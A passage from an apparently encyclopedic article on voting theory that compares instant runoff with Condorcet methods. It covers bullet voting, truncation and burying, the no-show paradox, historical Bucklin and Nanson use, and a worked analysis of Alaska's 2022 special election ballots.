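Brams and Fishburn anticipated this reply. They didn't expect voters to make such calculations routinely, and added that other voters' calculations might cancel them out. Hardly anyone on either side of the argument recommends that people stay home, and Graham-Squire and McCune call trying to bring about a no-show paradox "an absurd strategy" because such cases are rare and depend on small numbers of voters.

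Compromising is a more realistic option, and Graham-Squire and McCune make an exception for it in Alaska. They think Palin's supporters could have seen that she was too polarising to beat Peltola and that only Begich could win the seat for the Republicans. A voter who was confident of that didn't need to know the elimination order. Ranking Begich first might save him from elimination, and the voter would lose nothing important by doing so if Palin was going to be eliminated first anyway.

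Few voters seem to have tried it, then or later. The same three candidates ran again in November, with a fourth who took less than 2 percent, and Palin again received about 5,000 more first choices than Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune treat the August result as the best possible poll and conclude that voters didn't react to it strategically. That is a fair description of how people voted, but by November Peltola would have beaten Begich one-on-one as well, so Palin's supporters gave up nothing by staying with her.

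Whether the paradox still counts against instant runoff depends on the standard used to judge it. Graham-Squire and McCune consider the flaws in these elections undesirable, but mostly objectionable in hindsight, once someone can analyze the ballots. *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal, 2010) defines a paradox as an undesirable and surprising outcome, whether or not anyone planned it. Felsenthal wrote it after the House of Commons had backed a referendum on instant runoff, which the British call the alternative vote, and described the method as "highly paradoxical". Enough Palin supporters honestly ranked Begich second to elect the candidate they had put last. By Felsenthal's standard, this counts against instant runoff even though they couldn't have known what their votes would do.

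## The view that Condorcet counts invite bullet voting and abstention

A Condorcet count, unlike instant runoff, uses a voter's second choice from the start. A ballot that ranks A, B and C in that order counts as a vote for B against C even while A could still win, and that vote may make B win instead of A. Critics of Condorcet methods conclude that supporters of a strong candidate have a reason to leave their second choice off the ballot. They also cite a theorem that, with four or more candidates and enough voters, every Condorcet method sometimes gives people a better result if they stay at home.

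### How a second choice defeats the first

In the 100-voter electorate from the first section, 44 voters rank A, B, C, 20 rank B, A, C, and 36 rank C, B, A. B beats both rivals head to head, so any Condorcet method elects B. Now suppose all 44 of A's supporters mark only A.

| Contest | All 100 rank fully | A's 44 supporters mark only A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 44 to 56 | 44 to 56 |
| A against C | 64 to 36 | 64 to 36 |
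| B against C | 64 to 36 | 20 to 36 |

C now beats B, which creates a cycle. A's only defeat is by 12 votes, B's is by 16 and C's is by 28, so minimax by margins elects A. A's supporters get their favourite by keeping quiet about B. (Winning votes would still elect B, a fact on which defenders of Condorcet methods rely.)

The bullet votes take 44 votes away from B in the contest with C, which makes B's worst defeat bigger than A's. They don't improve any of A's own results. Nearly all of A's supporters have to join in, because although C overtakes B with 29 bullet votes, B's defeat stays smaller than A's until the number passes 40. A failed attempt does them no harm here. With fewer than 40 bullet votes B still wins, and C can't win in any case because A beats C so heavily. If A's supporters were sure how the other 56 people would vote, they could all mark only A without any risk.

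Burying B would take fewer people. Each voter who falsely ranks C above B removes a vote from B's side and adds one to C's, so 21 would be enough. But they would have to rank their least favourite candidate second, which a campaign may find harder to ask for than leaving second place blank.

The same arithmetic works in other three-candidate elections. Suppose a group prefers A to B and B to C, and B is the Condorcet winner. Let *p* be B's margin over A, *q* B's margin over C, and *r* A's margin over C. If *x* members of the group mark only A, minimax by margins elects A when

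*x* > *p* + *q* and *p* < *r*.

In the example, *p* is 12 and both *q* and *r* are 28. If *r* is smaller than *p*, the plan backfires once *x* exceeds *q* + *r*, because C then has the smallest defeat. If C beats A, C becomes the Condorcet winner once *x* exceeds *q*.

Both kinds of backfire could have happened in Alaska's special election of August 2022 if the state had used a Condorcet method. Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner, and 47,407 people ranked Mary Peltola first, Begich second and Sarah Palin third. Head to head, Begich led Peltola by 8,442 votes and Palin by 37,596, while Peltola led Palin by only 5,221. If at least 42,818 of those Peltola supporters had marked only her, minimax by margins would have elected Palin.

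Far fewer bullet votes from Palin's supporters would have done them the same sort of damage. If 8,443 of the 34,078 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had left Begich off, Peltola would have beaten both Republicans one-on-one, and any Condorcet method would have elected her. Donald Trump's reported advice to pick only one candidate was harmless to Palin's supporters under instant runoff, but under a Condorcet count it could have kept their second choice from winning.

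In the critics' example, A's supporters gain because C is strong enough to beat a weakened B but loses clearly to A. Not every electorate meets these conditions, but where they hold, voters have a reason to hide a preference, which instant runoff with three candidates never gives them.

### No Condorcet method is immune

A different rule for cycles wouldn't remove the problem altogether. Fishburn and Brams, who named the no-show paradox, proved in 1984 that under every Condorcet method, there are elections in which some voters get a better result by ranking only their top few candidates, in their true order, even though they have preferences among the rest. They called this sincere truncation. Kamwa and Moyouwou describe the result as a consequence of a theorem on abstention by the economist Hervé Moulin. But Moulin's theorem came four years later and applies only with four or more candidates,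 while the truncation result holds with three.

The result is also separate from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which almost every method with three or more candidates sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. Under plurality voting, for example, supporters of a hopeless candidate may do better by voting for someone else. Plurality is still safe from truncation, because voters choose only one candidate. But a method that is safe from truncation can't also guarantee to elect the Condorcet winner.

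A proof needs only 15 ballots, taken from Woodall. It assumes that the method always picks a single winner, breaking ties if necessary, and treats blanks in the usual way. It also allows more than one group to leave blanks.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A | – | – |
| 3 | B | – | – |
| 3 | C | – | – |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

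B beats A by 7 to 5, A beats C by 7 to 5, and C beats B by 7 to 5. Suppose the method resolves this cycle by electing A, and that the three voters who marked only A prefer B to C. If they had ranked all three candidates, B would have beaten C by 8 to 7 and, since B also beats A, would have been the Condorcet winner. Ranking everyone would therefore have given these three voters their second choice instead of their first.

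If the method elects B instead, the argument applies to the three voters who marked only B, assuming they prefer C to A. If it elects C, the argument applies to the three who marked only C, assuming they prefer A to B, so any rule for resolving cycles gives some group a reason to truncate.

Each case assumes that six other voters have marked only one candidate. Without such partly blank ballots, the proof would not apply to minimax with winning votes.

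Woodall uses these ballots to show that the Condorcet principle conflicts with later-no-harm, since adding B and C below A makes A lose. He handles ties differently, by shifting the proportions very slightly until the tie breaks. Without the shift, a rule that treats all voters and all candidates alike would have to declare a three-way tie here. The leads of 7 to 5 and 8 to 7 are large enough that the shift doesn't reverse them.

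Listing a second choice can also help a voter's first choice. Suppose the nine bullet voters fill in their ballots, three as A, B, C, three as B, C, A and three as C, A, B. Each head-to-head contest now ends 8 to 7, and the results again form a cycle. If the method elects A and the three A, B, C voters then list only A, C beats B by 7 to 5. C already beats A, so C wins, and these voters get their last choice. Adding a second choice therefore protects A here, although it hurt A in the earlier election. Woodall concludes that Condorcet methods fail later-no-help as well as later-no-harm.

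If the two people who ranked B, A, C on the same filled-in ballots change their minds and mark only A, they move A from second place to first but no longer help B against C. C now beats B by 7 to 6 and still beats A by 8 to 7, so A loses the election after gaining two first choices.

Woodall concluded from this that the Condorcet principle is "not desirable" when voters may leave candidates unranked. That is a judgment about which properties to give up, and the theorem doesn't settle it. His objection can't rest only on later-no-harm, because Descending Acquiescing Coalitions, the method he prefers to instant runoff, fails it too. A stronger reason, given in the previous paragraph, is that a Condorcet method can make a winning candidate lose because voters moved that candidate to the top of their ballots and left the rest blank.

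Compulsory full rankings would rule out bullet votes, but a voter's second choice could still affect whether their first choice wins. Hugh Warren, a council member of the Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group, gives an example with 99 fully ranked ballots. B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 50 to 49. If the method elects A, one person who ranked A, C, B can make A lose by switching to A, B, C, because B then beats C by 50 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner. If the method resolves the original cycle in favour of B or C instead, a single voter who ranks that winner first can make them lose in the same way.

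A bullet vote wouldn't have protected A. If Warren's voter had marked only A, then B and C would have tied at 49 each, and minimax would have elected B because B had no defeats. To keep A in office, a voter who truly prefers B to C would have to rank C above B. Warren shows that lower choices matter under a Condorcet count, but whether a voter should leave them blank depends on the other ballots.

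### Why staying home can pay

Moulin proved in 1988 that Condorcet methods can also reward abstention. With at least four candidates and 25 voters, every Condorcet method violates the participation criterion, meaning that in some elections a voter gets a better result by abstaining than by casting a sincere ballot.

Minimax can fail with only seven voters. Start with six.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
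| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 1 | D | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B | D |

Among six voters, A beats B and D beats C, both by 4 to 2. B beats D and C beats A, both by 5 to 1, and the other two contests are ties. B and C share the smallest worst defeat, a margin of 2, and a tie-break chooses B. If a seventh voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, B's defeat by A grows to 5 to 2, while C loses to both B and D by only 4 to 3. C therefore wins, so by voting, the seventh voter gets their third choice instead of their second. If the tie-break had chosen C, a seventh voter who ranked the candidates D, C, B, A would have made B the winner and also got their third choice instead of their second.

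*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) shows that no tie-breaking rule for minimax prevents the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by abstaining, once there are seven voters and four candidates. Kemeny's method, which elects the top candidate in the ranking of all candidates that agrees best with the ballots, already fails with four voters.

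The general theorem covers every Condorcet method, so its proof can't rely on a particular way of resolving cycles. It uses two consequences of participation. When voters join the electorate, the winner can't change to someone they like less, so if their first choice was already winning, that candidate still wins. When voters leave, the winner can't change to someone they like more, because then they would have done better by not voting in the first place. A winner they ranked last must therefore still win after they leave.

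The proof by Brandt and his co-authors can start from these ten ballots.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | D | C | A | B |
| 3 | B | D | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B | D |

Swapping A with D and B with C leaves the set of ballots unchanged, so it is enough to consider the case where the method elects A or B. The same steps, with the names swapped, cover C and D.

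1. Add two voters who rank A, B, C, D. By participation, the winner is still A or B. There are now twelve voters.
2. Suppose A is the winner at this point. Remove two of the B, D, C, A voters, who rank A last, and A must still win. Add one A, C, D, B voter, and A must win again. But on these 11 ballots C beats each of the others by 6 to 5, so a Condorcet method has to elect C. A therefore can't have been the winner among the twelve.
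3. That leaves B. Remove one D, C, A, B voter, who ranks B last, and B must still win. Then remove two C, A, B, D voters. The new winner can't be anyone they prefer to B, so it is B or D. Nine voters remain.
4. If it is B, add two voters who rank B, A, D, C. B must still win, but A now beats B and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.
5. If it is D, remove one A, B, C, D voter, who ranks D last, and add three who rank D, C, B, A. D must still win, but B now beats A and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.

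Every path ends with participation requiring one winner and the Condorcet principle requiring another. A Condorcet method must elect the Condorcet winner, so it violates participation at some step. The proof extends to elections with more candidates by placing the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot, where a Condorcet method that satisfied participation could never elect them.

Brandt and colleagues found the proof by computer. They wrote the two requirements as a huge logical formula and used a solver to check whether any rule could satisfy it. With twelve voters, no rule could. For up to 11 voters and four candidates, the solver produced a working rule, which proves that twelve is the exact threshold. The rule is a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of one-on-one margins, and 99.8 percent of the time that winner is also a minimax winner. Brandt and colleagues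 conclude that a committee of up to 11 people needn't worry about strategic abstention when it chooses among four options, but this applies to a committee that uses their table. Strategic abstention could be a problem for a committee of seven that uses ordinary minimax.

### Three candidates

Moulin also proved that with three candidates, voters never gain by abstaining under minimax by margins, provided a fixed order breaks ties. Suppose a new voter ranks X, Y, Z. Each one-on-one margin then changes by one vote.

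If X was winning, X's worst result improves by one and nobody else's can improve by more, so X still wins. If Y was winning, Y's worst result gets worse by at most one, while Z's gets worse by exactly one, so Z can't overtake Y. If Z was winning, voting can't make the outcome worse for the newcomer.

This argument fails with four candidates because the ballot then has two candidates in the middle. In the seven-voter example, the newcomer ranked A first, B second, C third and D last. B's weakest contest was against A and C's was against D, so the ballot hurt B and helped C in the contests where each was weakest.

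Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, prove that the exception is narrow in one sense. They consider methods whose result stays the same when every ballot is doubled, and assume that everyone ranks all three candidates. Under these conditions, the only Condorcet methods that never reward abstention are those that always choose from the minimax winners. A method that resolves cycles by the Borda count or by instant runoff doesn't always choose a minimax winner, so it can reward abstention even with three candidates. But many of the best-known Condorcet methods, including Schulze's, give the same result as minimax when there are only three candidates.

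The turnout argument therefore favours Condorcet in a race like Alaska's. Some of Palin's supporters could have elected Begich under instant runoff by staying home, whereas under minimax by margins no such group can gain by abstaining when there are three candidates.

When voters leave candidates unranked, it matters whether a Condorcet method measures defeats by margins. In Woodall's 30-ballot illustration of Descending Acquiescing Coalitions, 11 people rank A and then B, 7 rank only B, and 12 rank only C. B beats C by 18 to 12, C beats A by 12 to 11, and A beats B by 11 to 7. Minimax by margins elects A, whose only defeat is by one vote. But A appears on only 11 ballots, fewer than the 12 that rank C first. Woodall considers this kind of result hard to defend if the people who mark only C oppose A, but less serious if they are indifferent between A and B.

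Using winning votes avoids that result by electing B. But suppose two more people vote, both ranking B first and A second. A now beats B by 11 to 9 and C by 13 to 12, so A wins as the Condorcet winner. B would have won if the two new voters had stayed home or marked only B.

Electing C doesn't help either, because five more voters who rank C first and B second would make B the Condorcet winner. Woodall concludes that every Condorcet method must either allow winners like A in this example or sometimes make a candidate lose because of extra first-choice votes; instant runoff does neither.

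### The Bucklin record

The theorems can't show whether voters would notice any of this, so critics often look for evidence in Bucklin voting, which more than sixty American cities used in the early twentieth century. When no candidate had a majority of first choices, officials added second choices, and in many places then lower ones, so a voter's second choice could help defeat their first.

FairVote reports that Alabama used a form of Bucklin in 16 primary races between 1916 and 1930, and that on average only 13 percent of voters marked a second choice. In Cleveland's 1921 election, 72 percent are said to have marked only a first choice for mayor, a figure traced to *Proportional Representation*, a 1926 book by Clarence Hoag and George Hallett, who campaigned for a different voting system. A shortage of candidates doesn't explain this, since Teaching Cleveland (2010), a local history site,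 describes a field of seven. By comparison, Otis and Zawora put the median share of voters who used more than one ranking under instant runoff at 68 percent, as of 2021.

The Cleveland figures give only modest support to the usual story that voters learned over time to withhold their second choices. County election records for the 1915 mayoral race, the city's second under the system, show 103,229 first choices and 33,585 second choices, so about two-thirds of voters were already leaving the second choice blank. Six years later, the share was only a few points higher. The 1915 race did give voters a reason to be careful, because Peter Witt led on first choices by nearly 3,000 votes but lost to Harry Davis by 2,785 once officials had added the lower choices.

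Denver used a similar system from 1913, and Denver Public Library notes that the mayoral elections of 1923 and 1931 both went to a third round of counting. These third rounds only weakly support the conclusion some people draw from them, that voters there continued to use their lower choices, because a count also reaches the third round when too few people mark a second choice to give anyone a majority.

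Voters in Alabama had an especially good reason to leave the second choice blank. The state added second choices only to the totals of the two leading candidates. If a voter's favourite was one of those two, a second choice for the other cancelled out their own vote, and a second choice for anyone else had no effect. Marking a second choice could help only voters whose favourite had finished lower. Those voters had a lot to gain from it, but the 13 percent average suggests that many of them also left it blank, so strategy is probably not the whole explanation.

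The main reply is that Bucklin isn't a Condorcet method. FairVote itself, when arguing against Bucklin, groups it with approval voting and the Borda count and puts Condorcet voting in a different class. Under Bucklin, bullet voting can help a voter's favorite win. Suppose 44 people rank A, B, C, 46 rank B, A, C, and 10 rank C, B, A. No one has a majority of first choices, and once all second choices are added, B has 100 votes and A has 90. If 11 of A's supporters mark only A, B drops to 89 and A wins.

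Under a Condorcet count, those 11 people would achieve nothing, because B beats A by 56 to 44 whatever they do with their second choices. Even if all 44 of A's supporters mark only A, B still beats C by 46 to 10. A bullet vote hurts the rival directly under Bucklin, but under a Condorcet count it works only if a third candidate is strong enough to beat the rival once the rival loses those second choices. We therefore can't infer from low use of second choices under Bucklin how many voters would leave them blank under a Condorcet method, where the temptation arises in fewer elections and is harder to spot.

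In 1918 one American city, Marquette, Michigan, adopted a Condorcet method devised by the Melbourne professor E. J. Nanson (Gruber, 2025, *Nanson's voting method*). The method gave each candidate one point for a first choice, two for a second and three for a third, removed those with more points than average, and counted again. It never removes a Condorcet winner, because a candidate who beats every other one-on-one always has fewer points than average. If a voter marked only one of three candidates, the other two each received two and a half points. Compared with a full ranking, a bullet vote hurt the voter's second choice by adding half a point and helped the third choice by removing half a point.

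In 15 years, only three of Marquette's elections had three candidates. After the 1928 race, many people suspected that the supporters of Ralph Eldredge and William Janzen had agreed to rank each other's candidate second to push Simon Anderson into third place. Gruber calls the charge unsubstantiated, and Eldredge, who won, also had the most first choices. Anderson won the next three-way race, in 1932, and announced that he would move at once to repeal the system. The city went back to plurality voting in February 1933, after complaints about cost, complexity and manipulation. The strategy people complained about was burying, which requires voters to fill in their second choice.

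## The view that Condorcet counts withstand bullet voting and abstention

Defenders of Condorcet methods accept the theorems in the previous section, which prove that under every such method voters can sometimes get a better result by ranking fewer candidates or not voting. They reply that a well-designed count removes most of the incentive to do so, and that voters who act on what remains often get a winner they like less.

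Their case starts from a limit on what any group of voters can do. Suppose B is the Condorcet winner and a group would prefer A. The voters who prefer B to A are all outside the group, and they outnumber those who prefer A. Whatever the group writes on its ballots, A still loses to B one-on-one. The group can elect A only by making B lose to a third candidate, creating a cycle that the method then resolves in A's favour. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2016), in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, call this limit a classic result but warn that it doesn't make a Condorcet winner safe. The risk depends largely on how the method resolves cycles.

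### Winning votes as a defence

In the critics' 100-voter example, minimax by margins elects A if all 44 of A's supporters mark only A. Minimax by winning votes still elects B, because B's defeat by C counts as 36, while A's defeat counts as 56 and C's as 64. The bullet votes reduce B's total against C but leave C's at 36.

The same reasoning applies to any number of candidates, as long as everyone outside the group ranks all of them. Let B be the Condorcet winner among *n* voters, and suppose a group that prefers A to B shortens its ballots.

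1. More than *n*/2 voters prefer B to A. None of them belongs to the group, so A still loses to B by more than *n*/2 winning votes.
2. Before the group acted, every other candidate had fewer than *n*/2 votes against B. Shortening a ballot can't add a vote against B, so any defeat B now suffers has fewer than *n*/2 winning votes.
3. B's worst defeat is therefore smaller than A's, and minimax by winning votes can't elect A.

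If other voters also leave blanks, B may beat A with fewer than half of all ballots, and the proof no longer holds. The 15-ballot proof in the previous section relies on this case. Even then, B is safe from A's supporters as long as more voters rank B over A than rank any single candidate over B.

Winning votes give no such protection against burying, because a voter who falsely ranks C above B adds a vote to C's total against B. In the 100-voter example, the 21 voters needed to bury B would succeed under either measure.

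Many Condorcet methods use margins. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) cites a proof that only methods based solely on margins satisfy certain axioms, at least for the kinds of preferences relevant to political elections. It adds that this result doesn't decisively settle the choice.

### How many points a blank is worth

Some Condorcet methods use points instead of measuring defeats, so they need a rule for how many points unranked candidates receive. Kamwa (2021), in *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings*, compares three such rules. The pessimistic rule gives unranked candidates no points. The averaged rule divides the points for the blank places equally among them. The optimistic rule gives each of them the points for the next place on the ballot.

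Kamwa calculates the percentage of three-candidate elections in which some voters could gain by marking only their favourite. The figures below use the same equal-chance assumption that Kamwa and Moyouwou used for the Borda count.

| Method | Pessimistic | Averaged | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanson | 12.16 | 5.31 | 1.56 |
| Borda elimination | 6.02 | 4.88 | 4.77 |
| Borda count | 37.10 | 17.78 | 0 |
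| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two are Condorcet methods when everyone ranks every candidate. Borda elimination works like Nanson's method, except that it removes only the lowest scorer in each round instead of everyone with a below-average score.

The optimistic treatment looks best in the table, but it can severely hurt bullet voters. Suppose 40 people mark only X and 39 rank Y, Z, X. A first place is worth two points and a second place one, and every bullet vote for X gives one point to Y and one to Z. X gets 80 points, Y gets 118 and Z gets 79. The average is about 92, so Nanson's method removes X and Z and elects Y, although a majority put X first.

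The averaged treatment, which Marquette used, avoids this. Of the three treatments, it is the only one under which Nanson's method always elects the Condorcet winner even when ballots have blanks. The fairest figure for Nanson's method is therefore about 5 percent, which is less than half the pessimistic figure but well above instant runoff's zero.

Lieberman and Jones found a related trade-off in rules that fill several seats. One of them, *k*-Borda, elects the candidates with the most Borda points. In an example with five candidates and two seats under the pessimistic treatment, B has 13 points, C has 12 and A has 11. One voter ranks A, B and C in that order. By leaving C unranked, this voter reduces C's score to 10 and gets A elected alongside B.

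The optimistic treatment removes that incentive but creates another. In a second example, a voter ranks only A and B, and the totals are 12 for B, 11 for E and 10 for A. If the voter adds C, D and E at the bottom, E loses two points and A takes the second seat. Lieberman and Jones conclude that the pessimistic treatment encourages truncation and the optimistic one encourages burying. They find the same pattern in Chamberlin–Courant, a rule that chooses the committee whose members score best as the voters' representatives. Neither rule is a Condorcet method, but the Alaska ballots show a similar trade-off with winning votes.

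### Alaska's ballots under a Condorcet count

In *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, Clelland (2023) independently tabulated the August ballots and matched the totals that Graham-Squire and McCune published in 2022. Rosenman and Liang also confirm from the cast vote records that Begich was the Condorcet winner. He won his one-on-one contests even though about 30 percent of the ballots in Clelland's count ranked only one candidate.

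The table shows how changes to some voters' ballots would affect the minimax result. It uses the later set of counts, as in the earlier sections. In every row, Mary Peltola beats Sarah Palin by 91,265 to 86,044.

| Change to the ballots | Begich against Peltola | Begich against Palin | Winner by margins | Winner by winning votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87,888 to 79,446 | 101,217 to 63,621 | Begich | Begich |
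| 8,443 Palin–Begich–Peltola voters mark only Palin | 79,445 to 79,446 | 101,217 to 63,621 | Peltola | Peltola |
| 42,818 Peltola–Begich–Palin voters mark only Peltola | 87,888 to 79,446 | 58,399 to 63,621 | Palin | Begich |
| All 47,407 Peltola–Begich–Palin voters mark only Peltola | 87,888 to 79,446 | 53,810 to 63,621 | Palin | Begich |
| 24,268 Peltola–Begich–Palin voters falsely rank Palin second | 87,888 to 79,446 | 76,949 to 87,889 | Palin | Peltola |

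These results come from adding up the ballots, not from a published study. Alaskans cast those ballots under instant runoff, and voters and campaigns might have behaved differently under a Condorcet count. With Clelland's slightly different totals, the two bullet-voting thresholds would be 8,409 and 42,840.

The second row supports the defenders' claim that bullet voting often backfires. By bullet voting, these Palin supporters would make Peltola, their last choice, the Condorcet winner, so she would be elected even under a method that uses winning votes. Bullet voting couldn't have elected Palin, because her supporters already ranked her above Begich and she still lost to him.

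Peltola's supporters couldn't have elected her by bullet voting either. But measuring defeats by winning votes would have stopped those of them who ranked Begich second from accidentally electing Palin, since only 63,621 people ranked Palin above him, fewer than the 87,888 who ranked him above Peltola.

The last row is less favourable to the defenders. If just over half of those same Peltola voters had falsely ranked Palin second, Peltola would have won under winning votes and Palin under margins. Burying would therefore have worked under winning votes, the measure that protects better against bullet voting, and backfired under margins. A campaign would have had to persuade more than 24,000 Democratic-leaning voters to rank Palin above Begich, which seems unlikely, but marking only Peltola wouldn't have achieved anything.

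### Voters and candidates on one line

Condorcet methods offer a stronger guarantee against abstention when politics follows a single dimension, such as left to right. If voters prefer candidates closer to their own position, no group can gain by staying home. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) gives a short proof.

It needs only that the voters can be lined up so that, for every pair of candidates, everyone who prefers one is to the left of everyone who prefers the other. On an ordinary left-right political spectrum, the dividing point is halfway between the two candidates. Suppose the number of voters is odd, and let B be the middle voter's favourite.

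1. Compare B with any other candidate, A. The middle voter prefers B, and so does everyone on at least one side, because preferences between A and B switch only once along the row. That is a majority, so B is the Condorcet winner.
2. Now let any group that prefers A to B stay home. B loses none of the votes against A, while A loses some, so A still loses to B.
3. The remaining voters still stand in a row. If their number is odd, the new middle voter's favourite beats everyone. If it is even, the favourite of either of the two middle voters loses to nobody.
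4. Some candidate is therefore undefeated, and it can't be A. A method that elects an undefeated candidate whenever there is one, as minimax does, won't elect A.

If the number of voters is even at the start, B might only tie with A, but B beats A once the first voter is absent.

The result matters most with four or more candidates, because minimax by margins never rewards abstention with three. It covers the elections in which Moulin's theorem would otherwise allow voters to gain by abstaining. Mohsin contrasts this with instant runoff, under which some group of voters could gain by abstaining in up to about 95 percent of simulated one-dimensional elections with nine candidates.

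The proof doesn't extend to bullet voting. The 100-voter electorate fits on a line with B between A and C, yet A's supporters can elect A under margins by leaving B off their ballots. When people abstain, the remaining ballots still fit the line, but a bullet vote hides part of a voter's preferences and can create a cycle that the full rankings ruled out. Durand and colleagues make the same point about strategy in general. A Condorcet method is safe on a line only if voters must submit rankings that fit the line, and real ballots don't require that.

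Real preferences don't fit a line exactly either. If they did, only the two candidates at the ends could be anyone's last choice. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, call this restriction "totally inconsistent" with the rankings people give in elections with several candidates. Alaska's rankings came fairly close to fitting a line. With Begich in the middle, a full ranking breaks the pattern only if it puts him last, and about 6 percent of the voters who ranked more than one candidate put him last.

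### How often any strategy could work

Green-Armytage and his co-authors measured vulnerability more broadly by testing 54 rules on simulated three-candidate elections. Much of their evidence comes from Politbarometer, a German survey that asks people to rate politicians. They took 610 of these surveys from 1977 to 2008, usually with about 1,000 respondents each, and made an election out of every set of three politicians. This produced 126,637 elections based on opinions that respondents had no obvious reason to misreport.

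In each election, they found the winner under sincere voting. They then checked whether the voters who preferred another candidate could have elected that candidate by changing their ballots in any way. They also recorded how often sincere voting elected the candidate with the highest total rating.

| Rule | No group could gain (percent) | Highest-rated candidate wins (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
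| Instant runoff | 98.04 | 94.45 |
| Condorcet-Hare | 98.04 | 95.16 |
| Nanson | 84.64 | 95.19 |
| Minimax | 84.61 | 95.19 |
| Plurality | 77.49 | 90.27 |
| Approval | 71.88 | 95.37 |
| Borda count | 62.26 | 95.42 |

Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner if there isn't. It did as well as instant runoff at resisting strategy and slightly better at electing highly rated candidates. It also tied with instant runoff as the method most resistant to strategy when Green-Armytage and colleagues used American election surveys, a spatial model with eight issues, and the equal-chance assumption that Kamwa uses.

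Under minimax, some group could have gained in about 15 percent of the German elections, nearly eight times as often as under instant runoff. The same figure applies to Schulze's method, because the two methods agree when there are three candidates. Defenders can therefore point to one Condorcet method that resists strategy as well as instant runoff does, but they can't say the same of the methods organisations use most often.

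These percentages cover every kind of strategy, including burying and ranking a compromise candidate first, and don't separate out bullet voting. Green-Armytage and colleagues also count a blank as half a vote each way, so the study doesn't test winning votes. An election counts as vulnerable even if the strategy would need thousands of people with perfect information. The researchers say that how often voters would try such strategies is a different and much harder question.

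### Adding a Condorcet test

The strong result for Condorcet-Hare in the German data also has theoretical support. Green-Armytage and colleagues and Durand and colleagues independently proved that adding a test for a Condorcet winner to a voting rule never creates new opportunities for strategy, as long as the rule lets any majority elect whomever it wants when its members coordinate and know how everyone else will vote. Most familiar rules meet this condition, including instant runoff, plurality and the Borda count.

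Suppose no group can gain under the original rule, and let W be its winner when everyone votes sincerely. For simplicity, assume an odd number of voters, each of whom ranks every candidate.

1. No majority can prefer another candidate to W, because it could coordinate to elect that candidate. W is therefore the Condorcet winner and still wins after the test is added.
2. Suppose a group tries to elect V instead. V can't become the Condorcet winner, because most voters prefer W to V and none of them is in the group.
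3. V could then win only if the new ballots had no Condorcet winner and the original rule elected V from them. But in that case the group could have elected V under the original rule, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Durand and colleagues go further and prove that for most common rules, the test strictly reduces the set of elections open to strategy. Their proof uses a resistant Condorcet winner, a candidate such that, for every pair of rivals, more than half the voters prefer the candidate to both. Every Condorcet method elects such a candidate, and no group of voters who prefer a rival can prevent it, because the other voters are enough to keep the candidate ahead of everyone. With three candidates, a resistant Condorcet winner must be the first choice of more than half the voters. Begich had only 28.5 percent of first choices, so he did not qualify.

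For instant runoff with three candidates, Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that the test leaves the set of vulnerable elections unchanged, which explains the identical scores in the table. But the test may change which voters can gain and how. In the 100-voter electorate, instant runoff elects A, and nine of C's supporters can elect B by ranking B first. Condorcet-Hare elects B, and 29 of A's supporters can elect A by marking only A. Their bullet votes let C beat B by 36 to 35, which creates a cycle, so instant runoff decides the election and A wins.

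Peltola's supporters could have done the same in Alaska. If 37,597 of those who ranked Begich second had ranked only Peltola, Palin would have beaten Begich one-on-one and Condorcet-Hare would have elected Peltola. That is almost 80 percent of those voters, so the plan would have taken extraordinary discipline. Still, Condorcet-Hare, the Condorcet method with the best overall record, can reward a bullet vote where minimax by winning votes doesn't.

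For the doctoral thesis *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, Durand (2015) wrote software that searches for successful group strategies and ran it on several models of public opinion and on data from real voting experiments. Instant runoff and its Condorcet version resisted strategy very well, while the Borda count, approval voting and range voting, in which voters score each candidate, were especially vulnerable. Durand also searched for the least vulnerable rules in very small elections. With five voters and three candidates, the Condorcet version of instant runoff was the single least vulnerable rule.

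### Protecting first and last choices

Since Moulin's theorem rules out a complete guarantee that voters never gain by abstaining, Holliday and Pacuit defend two narrower guarantees that a Condorcet method can give. Positive involvement is the protection for a voter's first choice that instant runoff also provides. Negative involvement means that extra voters who rank a losing candidate last can't make that candidate win. Instant runoff fails negative involvement, as the example of the two voters whose car broke down shows.

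Holliday and Pacuit designed a Condorcet method called Split Cycle that satisfies both. It compares every pair of candidates and then removes some of the results.

1. In each cycle, find the win or wins with the smallest margin.
2. After checking every cycle, discard all of those wins. The remaining wins count as defeats, and a candidate with no defeats wins. If several have none, a tie-break decides.

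The minimax example from the previous section, in which a seventh voter arrives and ranks A, B, C, D, shows how this works.

| Win | Margin with six voters | Margin with seven voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 2 | 3 |
| B over D | 4 | 5 |
| D over C | 2 | 1 |
| C over A | 4 | 3 |
| A over D | Tie | 1 |
| B over C | Tie | 1 |

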